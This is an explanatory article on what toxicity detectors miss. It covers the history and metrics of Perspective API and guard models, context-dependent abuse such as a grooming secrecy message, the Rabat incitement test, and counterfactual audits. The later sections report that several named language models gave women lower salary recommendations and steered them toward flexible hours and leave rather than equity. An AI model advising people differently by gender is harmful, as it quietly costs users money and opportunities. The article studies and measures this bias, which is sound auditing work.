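# Harms that toxicity detectors miss: biased advice and abuse that depends on language, norms and relationships

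## What does a toxicity detector measure?

A toxicity detector is a program that scores or labels text as abusive or harmful. News sites and forums use them to sort readers' comments, and AI developers use them to clean training data and check what their models write. The term covers lists of banned words, classifiers trained on examples that people have labelled, and guard models. Guard models are language models trained to label requests to an AI system, or its answers, as safe or unsafe under a list of harm categories.

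Nearly all toxicity detectors take one piece of text at a time and judge it by its wording and apparent meaning. This surface-level detection works well on open insults and threats, but less well on hostile text without offensive words. It also cannot detect a harm that appears only when an AI system's answers to two different people are compared, because the detector never receives both answers together. Much of this is because the best-known detector was built to sort comments on websites.

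### A score for reader comments

"Toxicity" in this sense comes from the moderation of social media and news comment sections. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (Rauh, Mellor and colleagues, 2022) says the word grew out of research on online hate speech and became common only after the release of the Perspective API. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched the API in 2017 as a free service that took a comment from a website and returned a number between 0 and 1.

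*The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) traces the project to a meeting between Jigsaw staff and women whom the Gamergate harassment campaign had targeted. The staff came away with the idea that abuse matters because it silences people, and they built that idea into their definition of toxicity. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* describes a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make somebody leave the conversation. Besides this main score, the service offered separate scores for insults, threats, profanity, sexually explicit text and attacks on identity.

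So the definition covers manners and their effect on a conversation, but not whether a comment is true or is fair to people who will never read it. Even that effect is in doubt. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which removing toxic posts from people's feeds made them spend less time there, which suggests that the same post can drive one reader away and keep another reading.

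To turn this definition into a number, Jigsaw needed people's judgements. The clearest account of the method is in Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016), in *Ex Machina*, a joint study by Jigsaw and the Wikimedia Foundation that looked for personal attacks on Wikipedia's discussion pages and from which Perspective developed. It went as follows:

- At least ten paid online workers read each of about 116,000 comments and answered whether it contained a personal attack or harassment.
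- The share who answered yes became the comment's label. If seven of ten called it an attack, the label was 0.7.
- A program learned to predict that share from the short runs of characters in the comment. The letters of "thank", for example, turned out to be an important clue.
- Given a new comment, the program produced its own estimate of the share.

The score therefore predicts how a particular group of people would react. More people would probably call a comment an attack if it scored 0.9 than if it scored 0.6, but the higher-scoring comment is not necessarily nastier. Rieder and Skop point out that Perspective's scores also expressed likelihood, not severity. Its raters used a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic" and read each comment without the conversation around it. Perspective's public definition requires a toxic comment to be both rude and likely to drive someone away,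 but the raters' instructions required only one of the two.

Who rates the comments matters a good deal. Wulczyn and colleagues' workers agreed with each other only moderately, scoring 0.45 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. When a different pool of people rated comments for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), they found more comments benign than toxic at every level of Perspective's score, even the highest.

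Wulczyn and colleagues also gave the program only the comment's text, leaving out the author's past behaviour and the surrounding discussion. This was sensible because anyone could test the program by typing in examples, and it could work on sites other than Wikipedia. The choice shaped much of what came later, including Perspective, which kept the same design. As a result, the same words get the same score regardless of who writes them or to whom. Rauh and colleagues give the example of someone who mentions launching some faulty computer experiments and adds that they should all be killed, which looks like a call to murder without the first half of the remark.

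### From a score to a decision

To use a toxicity score, someone has to pick a threshold, the value above which the site acts. Coral's *Toxic Comments*, early instructions for a commenting system used by news publishers, set it at 0.8 by default. A commenter whose comment scored above the threshold got a warning and a chance to rewrite it. If the new version also scored above the threshold, it was held for a human moderator, who could publish or reject it.

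Any threshold can produce two kinds of error. In a made-up example, two harmful comments score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. With the threshold at 0.5, the detector catches the first harmful comment but lets the second through, which is a miss, or false negative. It also flags the harmless comment at 0.6, which is over-flagging, or a false positive. Raising the threshold to 0.7 removes the over-flagging but not the miss. Lowering it to 0.3 catches both harmful comments but still flags the harmless one at 0.6.

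To measure a detector's performance independently of the threshold, researchers usually use the AUC ("area under the curve"). It is the chance that the detector scores a random harmful text above a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The five comments make six pairs of one harmful and one harmless text. The harmful text scores higher in five of the six, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

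A classifier can have a high AUC and still make many mistakes, because most comments are harmless. Wulczyn and colleagues' classifier had an AUC of about 0.97, though on a test set to which they had added many comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks. About 0.9% of randomly chosen Wikipedia comments in their data were attacks. At the threshold they chose, 0.425, where misses and false alarms roughly balance, the classifier caught 63% of attacks, and 63% of its flags were correct. In 10,000 comments with 90 attacks, it would catch about 57 attacks, miss 33 and flag 34 harmless comments.

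Perspective's score is easy to misread in a similar way. Hartmann and colleagues explain that Jigsaw calibrated it on a collection that was half toxic and half non-toxic. No real comment section has that balance, so a score of 0.8 does not mean that eight in ten such comments on a given site are toxic. Users of the tool also disagreed on what score should count as toxic. *Digital Guardians* (2025) gives a recommended range of 0.7 to 0.9 for research, but ran its own tests on German newspaper comments at 0.38, 0.5 and 0.8. Many studies did not report their threshold.

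### Word lists, classifiers and guard models

The oldest kind of detector is a word list, which flags any text that contains a listed term. It takes very little computing power, and anyone can see why a comment was flagged. But Rauh and colleagues show that it both flags harmless text and misses harmful text. One slur for Native Americans is also the name of a kind of potato, so a list can flag a comment about food. A list of slurs would also miss the phrase "international bankers", even when the writer means it as an allusion to an antisemitic conspiracy theory.

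Trained classifiers replace the list of bad words with patterns learned from labelled examples. In training, the program adjusts the weight it gives each feature of the text until its predictions come close to the raters' labels. The first versions counted words or runs of characters, and even these beat hand-made lists in earlier research that Wulczyn and colleagues cite. Perspective later turned each word into a long series of numbers, with similar numbers for words used in similar ways, so that what the classifier learns about one insult also applies to its synonyms.

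*A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes the different design that Jigsaw used to add ten languages in December 2021. This model has no fixed vocabulary. It takes in the raw bytes that encode the text, compares blocks of one to four bytes at each position, and learns which blocks belong together. It was first trained to fill in gaps in billions of comments and web pages, then to detect toxicity using 38 million labelled records, most of them in English. It copes better with disguised spellings, such as "@" for "a", although its accuracy still falls as the disguise gets heavier.

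These classifiers are good at detecting explicit abuse. Lees and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.974 for the existing Perspective service on English comments from its own traffic. The classifiers can also be fast and need little computing power. A small version of the new model from Lees and colleagues could handle 1,000 requests a second on a single chip, with a typical delay of 45 milliseconds. Wulczyn and colleagues found their much simpler classifier about as good as the pooled judgement of three human raters, and ran it over 63 million Wikipedia comments, more than any team of moderators could have read. They estimated from the results that fewer than one in five attacks in 2015 led to a warning or a block within a week.

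The strength is narrow, though. On covert toxicity such as microaggressions, the new models reached an AUC of only about 0.60, even after extra training on that task. *Critical Perspectives* (2023) attributed the general problem to classifiers learning to recognize swear words better than malicious intent.

The third generation of detectors sorts text into categories of harm instead of giving one score for rudeness. Some are still the older kind of classifier with more outputs. The service described in Google Cloud's *Moderate text* returns a confidence score for each category and lets the customer set the thresholds. Its categories include politics and finance as well as illicit drugs, so a high score may only reflect a text's topic. OpenAI's moderation service has thirteen fixed categories.

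Guard models are language models that classify a user's request or an AI system's answer as safe or unsafe. With open models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, the operator can define harm in a written policy, which goes into the prompt with the text to be judged. The operator can then change the rules by editing the policy, whereas changing them for Perspective would have meant collecting new labels and retraining the classifier.

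Hartmann and colleagues consider this an improvement because the definition can fit the setting. They also see a drawback, which is that whoever writes the prompt now chooses the definition, and people track prompt versions no more carefully than they tracked model versions. They wrote a position paper and did not test these newer systems. The design of these systems still limits them, because a written policy helps only with harms that the operator thought to include, and only if the text the model receives contains the facts needed to recognise those harms.

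### How a comment filter came to grade language models

Around 2020, researchers needed a way to check whether language models wrote offensive text, and Perspective was free, quick and already familiar. The benchmark RealToxicityPrompts gave models about 100,000 text openings to complete and used Perspective to score the completions. HELM, a widely used suite of language-model tests, also adopted it. Hartmann and colleagues found 223 papers that used Perspective. Of these, 83 compared other detectors with it, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 50 used it to study online discussion, and 29 used it to filter training data.

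If Perspective removes text from the training data and then grades the resulting model, the grade won't show what Perspective wrongly removed or let through, because it makes the same mistakes when grading. Comparisons over time were also unreliable, because Jigsaw retrained the classifier without numbered versions that researchers could go back to. Hartmann and colleagues report that when other researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 went the other way. Rescoring HELM's 37 models changed their ranking.

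Even if Perspective had been perfectly stable, it would have been an odd choice for evaluating language models. Rauh and colleagues at DeepMind explained why in 2022. Their main point was that Perspective's definition of toxicity is about a reader who might leave a discussion, while many language-model benchmarks are about harm to the people a text describes, who may never read it. Perspective was also trained on comments from sites such as Wikipedia and the *New York Times*, whereas a language model may write a story, a summary or a long piece of advice. (The service scored only the first 501 characters of any input, so the score for a long answer depended on its opening.) Filtering comments also involves weighing abuse against the commenter's freedom of speech, which is not a consideration for a language model's output. Jigsaw itself advised against using the scores for fully automated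 moderation.

The same paper distinguishes between instance harms and distributional harms, which matters for biased advice. An instance harm is a single output that is harmful by itself, such as a slur. A distributional harm exists only across many outputs. For example, the sentence "he was a doctor" is harmless, but the pattern is harmful if nearly all the doctors a model writes about are men. A detector that scores texts one by one can count instance harms, but finding distributional harms requires comparing sets of outputs. Of the 17 benchmarks that Rauh and colleagues examined, 13 made such comparisons, but mostly of how models write about social groups. None directly measured whether a model led to an unequal share of money, jobs or other opportunities.

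Replacing Perspective with newer classifiers has not produced a common standard. In *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation*, Gugg, Niederländer and colleagues (2026) had the classifiers from four safety benchmarks judge the same model responses. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Kappa was below 0.2 in 22 of 24 comparisons, and the highest value was 0.38.

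Part of the reason is surely that these classifiers measure different things, although kappa can also be low when one of the labels is rare. One of the four checks whether a model refused a dangerous request, another checks whether it carried out a harmful instruction, and Perspective checks whether the wording is rude. Polite instructions for something dangerous would fail the first two checks but pass Perspective's. On the benchmark of harmful instructions, agreement between Perspective and the benchmark's own classifier was 0.006.

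### The end of the Perspective API

Perspective, which once handled 500 million requests a day, is about to close. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will run until 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw will not directly help users move to another tool. Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a separate product of this kind.

Forum operators seem to be moving to general-purpose language models. On its support site, the forum software maker Discourse advises users of its Perspective plug-in to use AI with automation rules instead. Discourse also describes customers who already sort posts with a language model that they can adapt to their own community's rules.

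The choice is less obvious for researchers. The most widely used open alternative, Detoxify, was trained on data that Jigsaw released for public competitions, so it uses Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. It covers seven languages, while Perspective covered eighteen. OpenAI's service is free, but the company can change the model without changing its name, which was one of the main complaints about Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts so that others can keep studying the old detector and compare new ones with it. They recommend using the archive only for historical comparison, and using human labels for new evaluations where possible.

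## Why can text without offensive words do harm?

A message can do harm without offensive words because the harm depends on what the message does to the reader. Polite words can frighten or shame someone, cut them off from their friends or get money out of them. *Defining and Detecting Toxicity on Social Media* (Sheth, Shalin and Kursuncu, 2021) gives the example of the remark "dressing like your grandmother", aimed at a teenager. Every word is harmless, but the remark belittles her. Between close friends, it might only be teasing.

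Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) argue in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* that detectors both miss some abuse and flag some harmless speech because they classify messages by their form (wording) and not their function (what they do). For example, HateCheck, a public set of test sentences for hate speech detectors, has two sentences with different functions that share the word "queer": an insult and a sentence about fighting for queer rights.

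They tested part of this on five open systems and concluded that all five still classified text largely by its form. They did not test whether a system built to recognise function would do better, because the test sets needed for that don't exist yet. Two of the three authors work at Tuteliq, a company that builds detection systems.

### Meaning more than the words state

Pragmatics, the branch of linguistics and philosophy that studies how people use language in context, has several concepts for the difference between what words mean and what a speaker does with them.

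An implicature is something a speaker means without stating it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to a party, and she replies, "I have to work." She means that she isn't going. If Alan had asked what she was doing today, the same reply would have meant only that she was going to work.

Implicatures can do damage too. The philosopher H. P. Grice, who introduced the term, imagined a reference letter for a candidate for a philosophy job that praises only the candidate's English and regular attendance at tutorials. Anyone on the hiring committee would understand that the candidate is weak at philosophy, but a toxicity detector would register only the two compliments. Grice held that a reader works this out from the ordinary meaning of the words, the assumption that the writer is trying to be helpful, the context and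 background knowledge. A language model may have learned much of this background knowledge in training, but it lacks the context of a particular exchange unless somebody supplies it or the text reveals it.

A presupposition is something a speaker takes for granted. "Have you cheated again?" takes for granted that you cheated before, and you concede the point whether you answer yes or no. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) explains that presuppositions usually survive when a speaker turns a statement into a question or denies it. Hearers also tend to adjust their beliefs to fit, which philosophers call accommodation. Someone who reads the question in a group chat may therefore come to believe that you cheated before, although nobody asserted it. A detector can be trained to recognize this use of "again", but it can't determine from the question whether the accusation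 is true.

A speech act is what a speaker does in saying something, such as promising, ordering or threatening. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example "You'll be more punctual in the future", which could be a prediction, a command or a threat.

Whether words do harm sometimes depends on the speaker's authority. According to MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, the philosopher Rae Langton argues that some racist utterances are themselves acts of subordination because they rank people as inferior and take powers away from them. The speaker needs authority to do this, just as a passer-by who shouts "fault" at a tennis match can't make the call that an umpire makes with the same word. Likewise, a "whites only" sign on a restaurant door keeps people out, but a history teacher can quote it without excluding anyone.

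### Three limits of judging one text at a time

A detector can fail on harm of this kind for three different reasons, and they call for different remedies.

The simplest reason is that the detector has not learned the expression. Sheth and colleagues list ordinary words that have become insults, such as "Karen", "snowflake" and "thirsty". A reader who knows the usage can recognise the insult from the text, so a detector can learn it too, given enough labelled examples. HateCheck offers some support for this. The four models in its original tests handled harmless swearing almost perfectly but labelled most friendly uses of reclaimed slurs as hateful. Sabadin and colleagues attribute the difference to training data, in which swearing for emphasis is common and slurs used in solidarity are rare. The data also needs to be kept up to date as slang changes.

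More data won't help a detector when the text leaves out the fact that determines whether it is harmful. If the same sentence can be a threat or a harmless prediction, even a million examples will include it under both labels, and the detector can't tell the two apart from the text alone.

The harm can also be a pattern across many outputs, like the distributional harms that Rauh and colleagues described. Suppose an AI adviser can give either of two polite, reasonable answers, A or B. Giving everyone A would be fair, and so would giving everyone B. A detector that judges each answer alone therefore has to pass both, or it would block a fair adviser. It will then also pass an adviser that gives A to men and B to women, such as a chatbot that suggests a lower salary to a woman than to an equally qualified man. This can happen even when each answer is complete and the detector interprets it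 correctly.

### Errors that no text-only rule can avoid

The missing-fact limit has a short proof, and an example from Sabadin and colleagues illustrates it. An adult stranger writes to a 13-year-old, "don't tell your mum about our chats", and the child's older sibling sends the same message while planning a surprise present. The sibling's message is harmless, but the stranger's is a way of isolating the child, which research on grooming treats as part of the abuse. Only the sender, the recipient and the rest of the conversation distinguish the two.

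Suppose a text occurs many times, and a share p of those occurrences are harmful. A text-only rule receives the same input every time, so it has to treat every occurrence alike:

- If the rule lets the text through, it is wrong about every harmful occurrence, a share of p.
- If it flags the text, it is wrong about every harmless occurrence, a share of 1 − p.

The rule's error rate is therefore at least the smaller of these shares, min(p, 1 − p). Flagging at random does not help. A rule that flags the text with probability q has an error rate of q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p, which is a weighted average of the two shares and so can't be below the smaller one.

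In an invented example, 30 of 1,000 occurrences of the secrecy message come from strangers with bad intentions and 970 from siblings planning a surprise, so p is 0.03. The table also includes a rule that checks whether the sender's account is already among the child's contacts. Twenty-eight of the 30 strangers have unfamiliar accounts, as do 20 of the 970 siblings, perhaps because they have new phones.

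| Rule | Harmful messages missed | Harmless messages flagged | Total errors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Let every copy through | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Flag every copy | 0 | 970 | 970 |
| Flag copies from unfamiliar accounts | 2 | 20 | 22 |

The best text-only rule is right 97% of the time but catches none of the harmful copies, so a low overall error rate means little when harmful uses are rare. The AUC shows the problem better. Every harmful copy gets the same score as every harmless copy, and ties count as half, so the AUC for this message is 0.5.

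The account information reduces total errors only from 30 to 22, but it reduces misses from 30 to 2. The bound still holds, but it now applies separately to familiar and unfamiliar accounts. Extra information cannot raise the minimum number of errors, because a rule doesn't have to use it.

A platform might reasonably decide that missing a groomer is much worse than flagging a sibling. If one miss is as bad as c false alarms, the platform should flag the text whenever p exceeds 1/(1 + c). With c at 50, the cut-off is about 0.02, so in this example the platform would flag all 1,000 copies and accuse 970 siblings. Weighting the errors changes who they harm, but it doesn't make the rule any better at telling groomers from siblings.

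How much this matters in practice depends on how often the same text is harmful in one situation and harmless in another. If p is the share of a text's uses that are harmful, the minimum error across all texts, called the Bayes error, is the average of min(p, 1 − p), weighted by how often each text occurs. It is zero if every text is always harmful or always harmless, which is probably close to true for many insults and threats. It is likely to be larger for short messages, which give fewer clues to their situation.

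Nobody seems to have measured it for these harms. Sabadin and colleagues made up the secrecy pair and know of no public dataset, in any language, with such pairs for grooming, coercion or scams.

### Toxicity as a relation between message, audience and norms

If the same text can be harmful in one place and harmless in another, toxicity can't be a property of the text alone. Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2025) start from this idea in *Redefining Toxicity*. In their Contextual Stress Framework, they treat toxicity as a property of an event, which consists of a message, its context and its recipient. The context includes the surrounding words, the situation, what the participants know, their culture and other social facts.

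For each member of the audience, the framework rates from 0 to 1 how far the person perceives the message as breaking a norm (v) and how much stress it causes them (s). A function g(v, s) combines the two into that person's share of the toxicity. Berezin and colleagues allow any function that never falls when v or s rises and is zero when either is zero. Multiplying v and s would work, and so would taking the smaller of the two.

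Bad news can be very stressful, but it does not count as toxic if it breaks no norm. A vicious insult in Chinese is also not toxic if the only person who receives it can't read Chinese, though it would become toxic if it reached somebody who could. A flirtatious joke meant as a compliment can count as toxic if the recipient finds it inappropriate and distressing, for example because the speaker has power over them.

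The framework can score a message for a whole group by taking a weighted average over the group's members, and the result depends heavily on the weights. Suppose ten people read a remark with a toxicity of 0.8 for its target and zero for everyone else (again, invented numbers). The group score is 0.08 with equal weights and 0.4 if the target carries half the weight. Berezin and colleagues accept this kind of dependence and ask anyone who builds a system on the framework to state whose reaction it estimates.

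They also argue that giving an ordinary text classifier context as an additional input isn't enough. For example, Perspective's raters read each comment without the conversation around it, so a classifier given the conversation but trained on their labels would only get better at predicting the judgements of people who hadn't seen it.

The framework is not a working detector, and it leaves open how to measure stress. Berezin and colleagues admit that someone may be stressed at the time of a message for other reasons. In an earlier version of their paper, they used the share of negative replies to a post as a stand-in, but that measure can make an unpopular opinion look abusive. In the newer version, they warn against treating majority disapproval or coordinated reporting as proof of toxicity.

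More seriously, the framework can miss harm when victims don't know that anything is wrong. A child who receives the secrecy message from a stranger may feel flattered, with no sense of a broken norm and no stress. Then v and s are both zero, and so is the toxicity, unless whoever applies the framework also counts other people, such as the child's parents. A woman who gets worse advice than a man is in a similar position if she never sees his. The framework explains well why a remark hurts one person and not another, but it is better suited to harms that people notice.

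### The Rabat test for incitement

Lawyers had faced a version of this problem before anyone built a guard model. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires states to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. Courts then have to decide which statements qualify. OHCHR's *Report of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2013) describes a series of workshops on this question, involving some 45 experts, that ended in Rabat, Morocco. On 5 October 2012 the experts adopted the Rabat Plan of Action. The official United Nations text contains a six-part test:

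- Context: what was the social and political situation when the speaker made the statement?
- Speaker: what position or status does the speaker have, especially with this audience?
- Intent: did the speaker mean to incite? Negligence and recklessness are not enough.
- Content and form: how direct and provocative was the statement, and what style and arguments did the speaker use?
- Extent: how public and frequent was the statement, how many people did it reach, and could they act on it?
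- Likelihood: was there a reasonable probability that it would lead to action against the group?

A detector that receives only a post can assess its content and form, and may find some evidence of intent. Most other factors that affect harm, such as the speaker's influence, the size of the audience and current events, require information from outside the post. A sentence about driving a minority out of town might be an empty boast if it comes from an anonymous account with three followers, but an instruction if it comes from a militia leader during a riot.

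The Rabat test is for criminal law, and its threshold is deliberately high. According to *Threshold test* (2022), a one-page summary, a statement has to meet all six parts to count as a crime. A statement that fails the test can still be harmful. The plan distinguishes between criminal speech, speech that may justify a civil suit or administrative sanctions, and speech that justifies none of these but still raises concerns about tolerance and civility. Much of what toxicity detectors look for probably belongs in the last group.

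The test also uses context for a different purpose than the Contextual Stress Framework does. A court needs proof of intent and a risk of action against the group, whereas Berezin and colleagues can count a message as toxic without hostile intent, because of how the recipient experiences it. The unwelcome joke can therefore be toxic under their framework without meeting the court's test. So even a detector with complete information would need someone to decide which kind of harm it should look for.

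### Could a capable model infer the context?

One objection is that a good language model does more than match words and can often guess the situation from small clues, as people do. In the secrecy example, "your mum" hints that the sender comes from outside the family home, because a brother or sister would normally write "don't tell Mum". A capable model could notice that and treat the message as more suspicious than the invented figures suggest.

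This is a good reason not to exaggerate the missing-fact limit, but the limit remains. An aunt or family friend planning a surprise would also write "your mum". The model is in effect estimating p from the wording. Better models make better estimates, but even a perfect estimate leaves an error of min(p, 1 − p), which can't be reduced without another fact. People who want to avoid detection can also choose wording that harmless senders use, which pushes p back towards the middle.

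Experiments show that more capable models detect harm better when the text contains the information needed to judge it. Sabadin and colleagues tested how well guard models distinguish implicit hate (hostility to a group without slurs, profanity or open insults) from harmless sentences that resemble hate. Averaged over nine languages, the AUC was 0.65 for a small guard model and 0.81 for each of two larger ones. In Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters, the larger models scored between 0.54 and 0.59, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

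Native speakers did better than the models in nearly every comparison. They judged the same isolated sentences, so the models' remaining errors are mostly failures to understand the language, which training can reduce. The guard models were also small ones from 2025, used here for something other than their intended purpose of checking requests to AI systems, and the best current models may well do better. Better language understanding would not settle cases like the secrecy pair, because a native speaker couldn't settle them from the text alone either.

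Giving the model more context addresses the problem more directly, although the detector is then no longer text-only. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reviews earlier studies in which this produced modest gains. The studies used F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of harmful posts a detector catches with the share of its flags that are correct. Adding usernames and article titles raised F1 by 5 points in one study. In another, adding article titles and earlier comments raised it by 2 points, and by 6 when the detector also had to identify the type of hate.

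But generic context often made no difference or made results worse. This is consistent with the proof, which covers the best possible rule, because a real classifier has to learn which facts matter and irrelevant ones can mislead it. *Context Matters* (2025) takes a more selective approach, adding the post that the abusive message answers and information about the accounts. *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* (2026) finds that most systems still classify comments in isolation, often without even the comment being answered.

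Using context also intrudes on privacy. A system needs information about who the child talks to, and perhaps their earlier messages, to tell the stranger from the sibling, and most of those conversations will be innocent. Sabadin and colleagues acknowledge that reading for function exposes more private speech to analysis, and Berezin and colleagues warn that others could use their framework to justify intrusive surveillance. When the context is missing, Berezin and colleagues want a detector to report its uncertainty, abstain or pass the case to a human reviewer. This avoids a confident mistake, but the reviewer will also need the missing facts.

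## How can advice be biased when no single answer is offensive?

Advice from an AI system is biased when the system would advise two people in the same position differently because of who they are. Suppose a chatbot tells a woman to ask for a salary of $150,000 and to bring up flexible hours. That could be good advice. It is biased only if the chatbot would have told an equally qualified man to ask for $160,000 and company shares.

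An AI system shows indirect bias when it gives systematically different answers to otherwise identical people based on an identity cue, even though no single answer is offensive by itself. An identity cue is anything that signals a person's group to the model, such as a name, a dialect, earlier conversation or a stated label.

The definition can be made exact. Write r for the request, and a and b for two identity cues. Language models usually answer the same request a little differently each time, so each version of the request has a range of possible answers. Let m be something measurable in an answer, such as the recommended salary. The gap is then

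Δ = E[m | r, a] − E[m | r, b]

where E is the average over all the answers the model might give. The model has an indirect bias on m if the gap isn't zero and none of the answers is offensive. The same model can have a large gap in salary and none in politeness, so calling a model unbiased means little without saying what somebody measured.

An answer that calls women bad negotiators is a different problem, because a reader can recognise it from that answer alone. The same is true of a polite stereotype such as "Women usually value flexibility over pay", which contains no insult but makes an explicit claim about women.

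Indirect bias is different from "indirect discrimination" in law, which occurs when an organisation applies one neutral rule to everyone and the rule puts one group at a disadvantage. A minimum height for police officers, for example, excludes more women than men. With indirect bias, the model treats people differently. Recommending a lower salary because of a woman's name is closer to what lawyers call direct discrimination, although whether discrimination law covers a chatbot's advice is a separate question. Dialect is harder to classify, because a model that reacts to certain grammar may treat everyone who uses it alike and still disadvantage mostly Black users.

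### The counterfactual audit

A counterfactual audit measures the gap by holding a request fixed, changing only a sign of the asker's identity, and comparing the answers. For salary advice, it goes roughly like this:

1. Write a request and fix every detail that ought to affect the answer. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025), for example, set its salary questions in Denver in 2024.
2. Make copies that differ only in the identity cue. Using several names for each gender helps, because one name may also suggest an age, a race or a social class.
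3. Send each copy many times, in separate conversations, so that no answer affects the next.
4. Turn each answer into something countable, such as a dollar figure or the position of an item in a list.
5. Compare the averages and calculate how easily chance alone could have produced the gap.

Repeating the question matters because a single pair of answers can easily hide an average gap. Suppose a model always recommends either $150,000 or $160,000, and gives the higher figure to 60% of men and 40% of women. The average gap is $2,000 in men's favor. If a user asks once as a man and once as a woman, the man gets the higher figure 36% of the time, the woman gets it 16% of the time, and the two figures match the other 48%. The user therefore has a 64% chance of seeing no gap or a gap in the wrong direction.

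With 25 answers for each gender, the $2,000 gap is only about 1.4 times its standard error (the typical size of chance variation), so it could easily be due to chance. With 400 answers each, the gap is almost six times its standard error, and chance is no longer a plausible explanation. Even then, the bias is a property of the two sets of answers, and no woman in the example can point to her $150,000 as the biased answer, because 40% of men got the same one.

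Auditors can also detect bias without knowing the right answer. In *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern*, Geiger, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2024) chose salary negotiation partly because no correct opening offer exists. They sent 98,800 prompts to each of four versions of ChatGPT, varying the new employee's gender, university and degree subject, and wrote some prompts from the employee's side and others from the employer's. All four versions recommended significantly different salaries by gender, though the gaps were smaller than those for university and subject.

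Because the audit has no right answer to compare against, it can't show which group got the better advice. A higher opening demand might win more money or annoy the employer. Researchers have used the same design to study advice on money, health and law, where it is sometimes easier to say which answer is worse.

### Two audits of career advice

Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, examined advice on everything a candidate might negotiate, not just salary. For their first, exploratory study, they wrote open-ended requests for negotiation advice, modelled on how mid-level and senior professionals had used an AI coaching tool in executive courses at two American universities. The candidate was a man or a woman, aged 35 or 45, and a marketing manager, an IT manager or a management consultant. The requests stated the candidate's gender explicitly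 but gave few other details, so the model's advice could cover many topics.

Across 6,000 queries, men got higher salary recommendations in all six combinations of age and occupation. The average gap was $2,408, with a 95% confidence interval from $2,097 to $2,720.

Born and colleagues then extracted the employment terms that the answers suggested negotiating. Standard terms such as health and retirement benefits came up about equally often for both genders, but less standard terms did not. Women received most of the mentions of childcare support (80%) and parental leave (69%), while men received most of the mentions of client engagement (89%), severance packages (64%), and stock options and other equity (61%).

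The second study tested the same pattern more strictly. Born and colleagues preregistered it, recording their hypotheses before they collected the data. They sent 20,000 queries to each of four models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. This time only the candidate's first name and matching pronouns indicated gender. Each model recommended a target salary and a range, then ranked 25 employment terms taken from the first study.

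All four models recommended higher salaries for men. The pooled gap was $5,820, but individual gaps ranged from $1,594 for Llama to $15,915 for Claude. Each model answered the same number of queries, so the pooled gap is roughly the average of the four. Claude's gap makes up about two-thirds of the sum of the four gaps, and the other three average only about $2,500. Born and colleagues put more weight on the shared direction of the gaps than on the pooled figure, which seems right.

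The gaps were also modest compared with the ordinary variation in the recommendations. Cohen's d, which divides a gap by the standard deviation, was between 0.14 and 0.56 for the four models. If the recommendations follow a bell curve, a random man's figure would be higher than a random woman's 54% of the time at the low end of that range and 65% at the high end (AUCs of 0.54 and 0.65). Somebody guessing a candidate's gender from one salary recommendation would therefore do only somewhat better than a coin toss, even with the most biased model.

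The models gave men wider bargaining ranges too. Claude's ranges averaged $60,596 for men and $53,704 for women.

For the ranking task, Born and colleagues reported odds ratios. A value above 1 means that the models tended to rank the term higher for women, and a value below 1 means that they tended to rank it higher for men. The largest differences were:

| Ranked higher for women | Odds ratio | Ranked higher for men | Odds ratio |
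|---|---:|---|---:|
| Remote or hybrid work | 2.32 | Stock options or other equity | 0.61 |
| Parental leave | 2.26 | Relocation assistance | 0.63 |
| Flexible hours | 1.61 | Severance package | 0.73 |
| Reduced hours or part-time work | 1.48 | Technology and equipment | 0.75 |
| | | Salary increases | 0.75 |

For example, if a term has a 50% chance of reaching a certain position in a man's list, its chance in a woman's list is about 70% with an odds ratio of 2.32 and about 38% with an odds ratio of 0.61.

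Of the 25 terms, the models ranked 10 significantly higher for women and 14 significantly higher for men. The remaining term, wellness programmes, showed no significant difference. In the first study, advice to women had mentioned mental health support and wellness programmes about twice as often as advice to men, so that difference did not clearly reappear in the stricter test.

The audit covers American jobs, English prompts and stereotypically White names. It also describes four particular model versions, and companies replace those often.

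### Why flexible hours are harder to notice than a lower salary

Candidates can check a salary by looking up pay ranges for similar jobs or asking a colleague, and pay-transparency rules have made this easier. But there is no published figure for how high parental leave should rank in a list of priorities. Each suggestion is also reasonable in itself. Many women and men want flexible hours, so a woman who reads this advice may well find it thoughtful.

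The advice differs partly in what it leaves out or puts near the bottom. A candidate who doesn't think of asking for equity is unlikely to notice that the chatbot didn't suggest it. And because the chatbot mentioned the standard benefits about equally often for men and women, the two kinds of answer would look fairly similar even to someone who saw both.

Born and colleagues point out that employers are better placed than candidates to detect unequal treatment. An employer usually has the records needed to compare what it offered to men and women. A candidate sees only the advice they received and would have to run an audit to find out what a candidate of the other gender would be told.

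But a salary gap isn't easy to notice either. GPT-5.4-mini's bargaining ranges were more than $55,000 wide, so a reader could easily miss a difference of a few thousand dollars.

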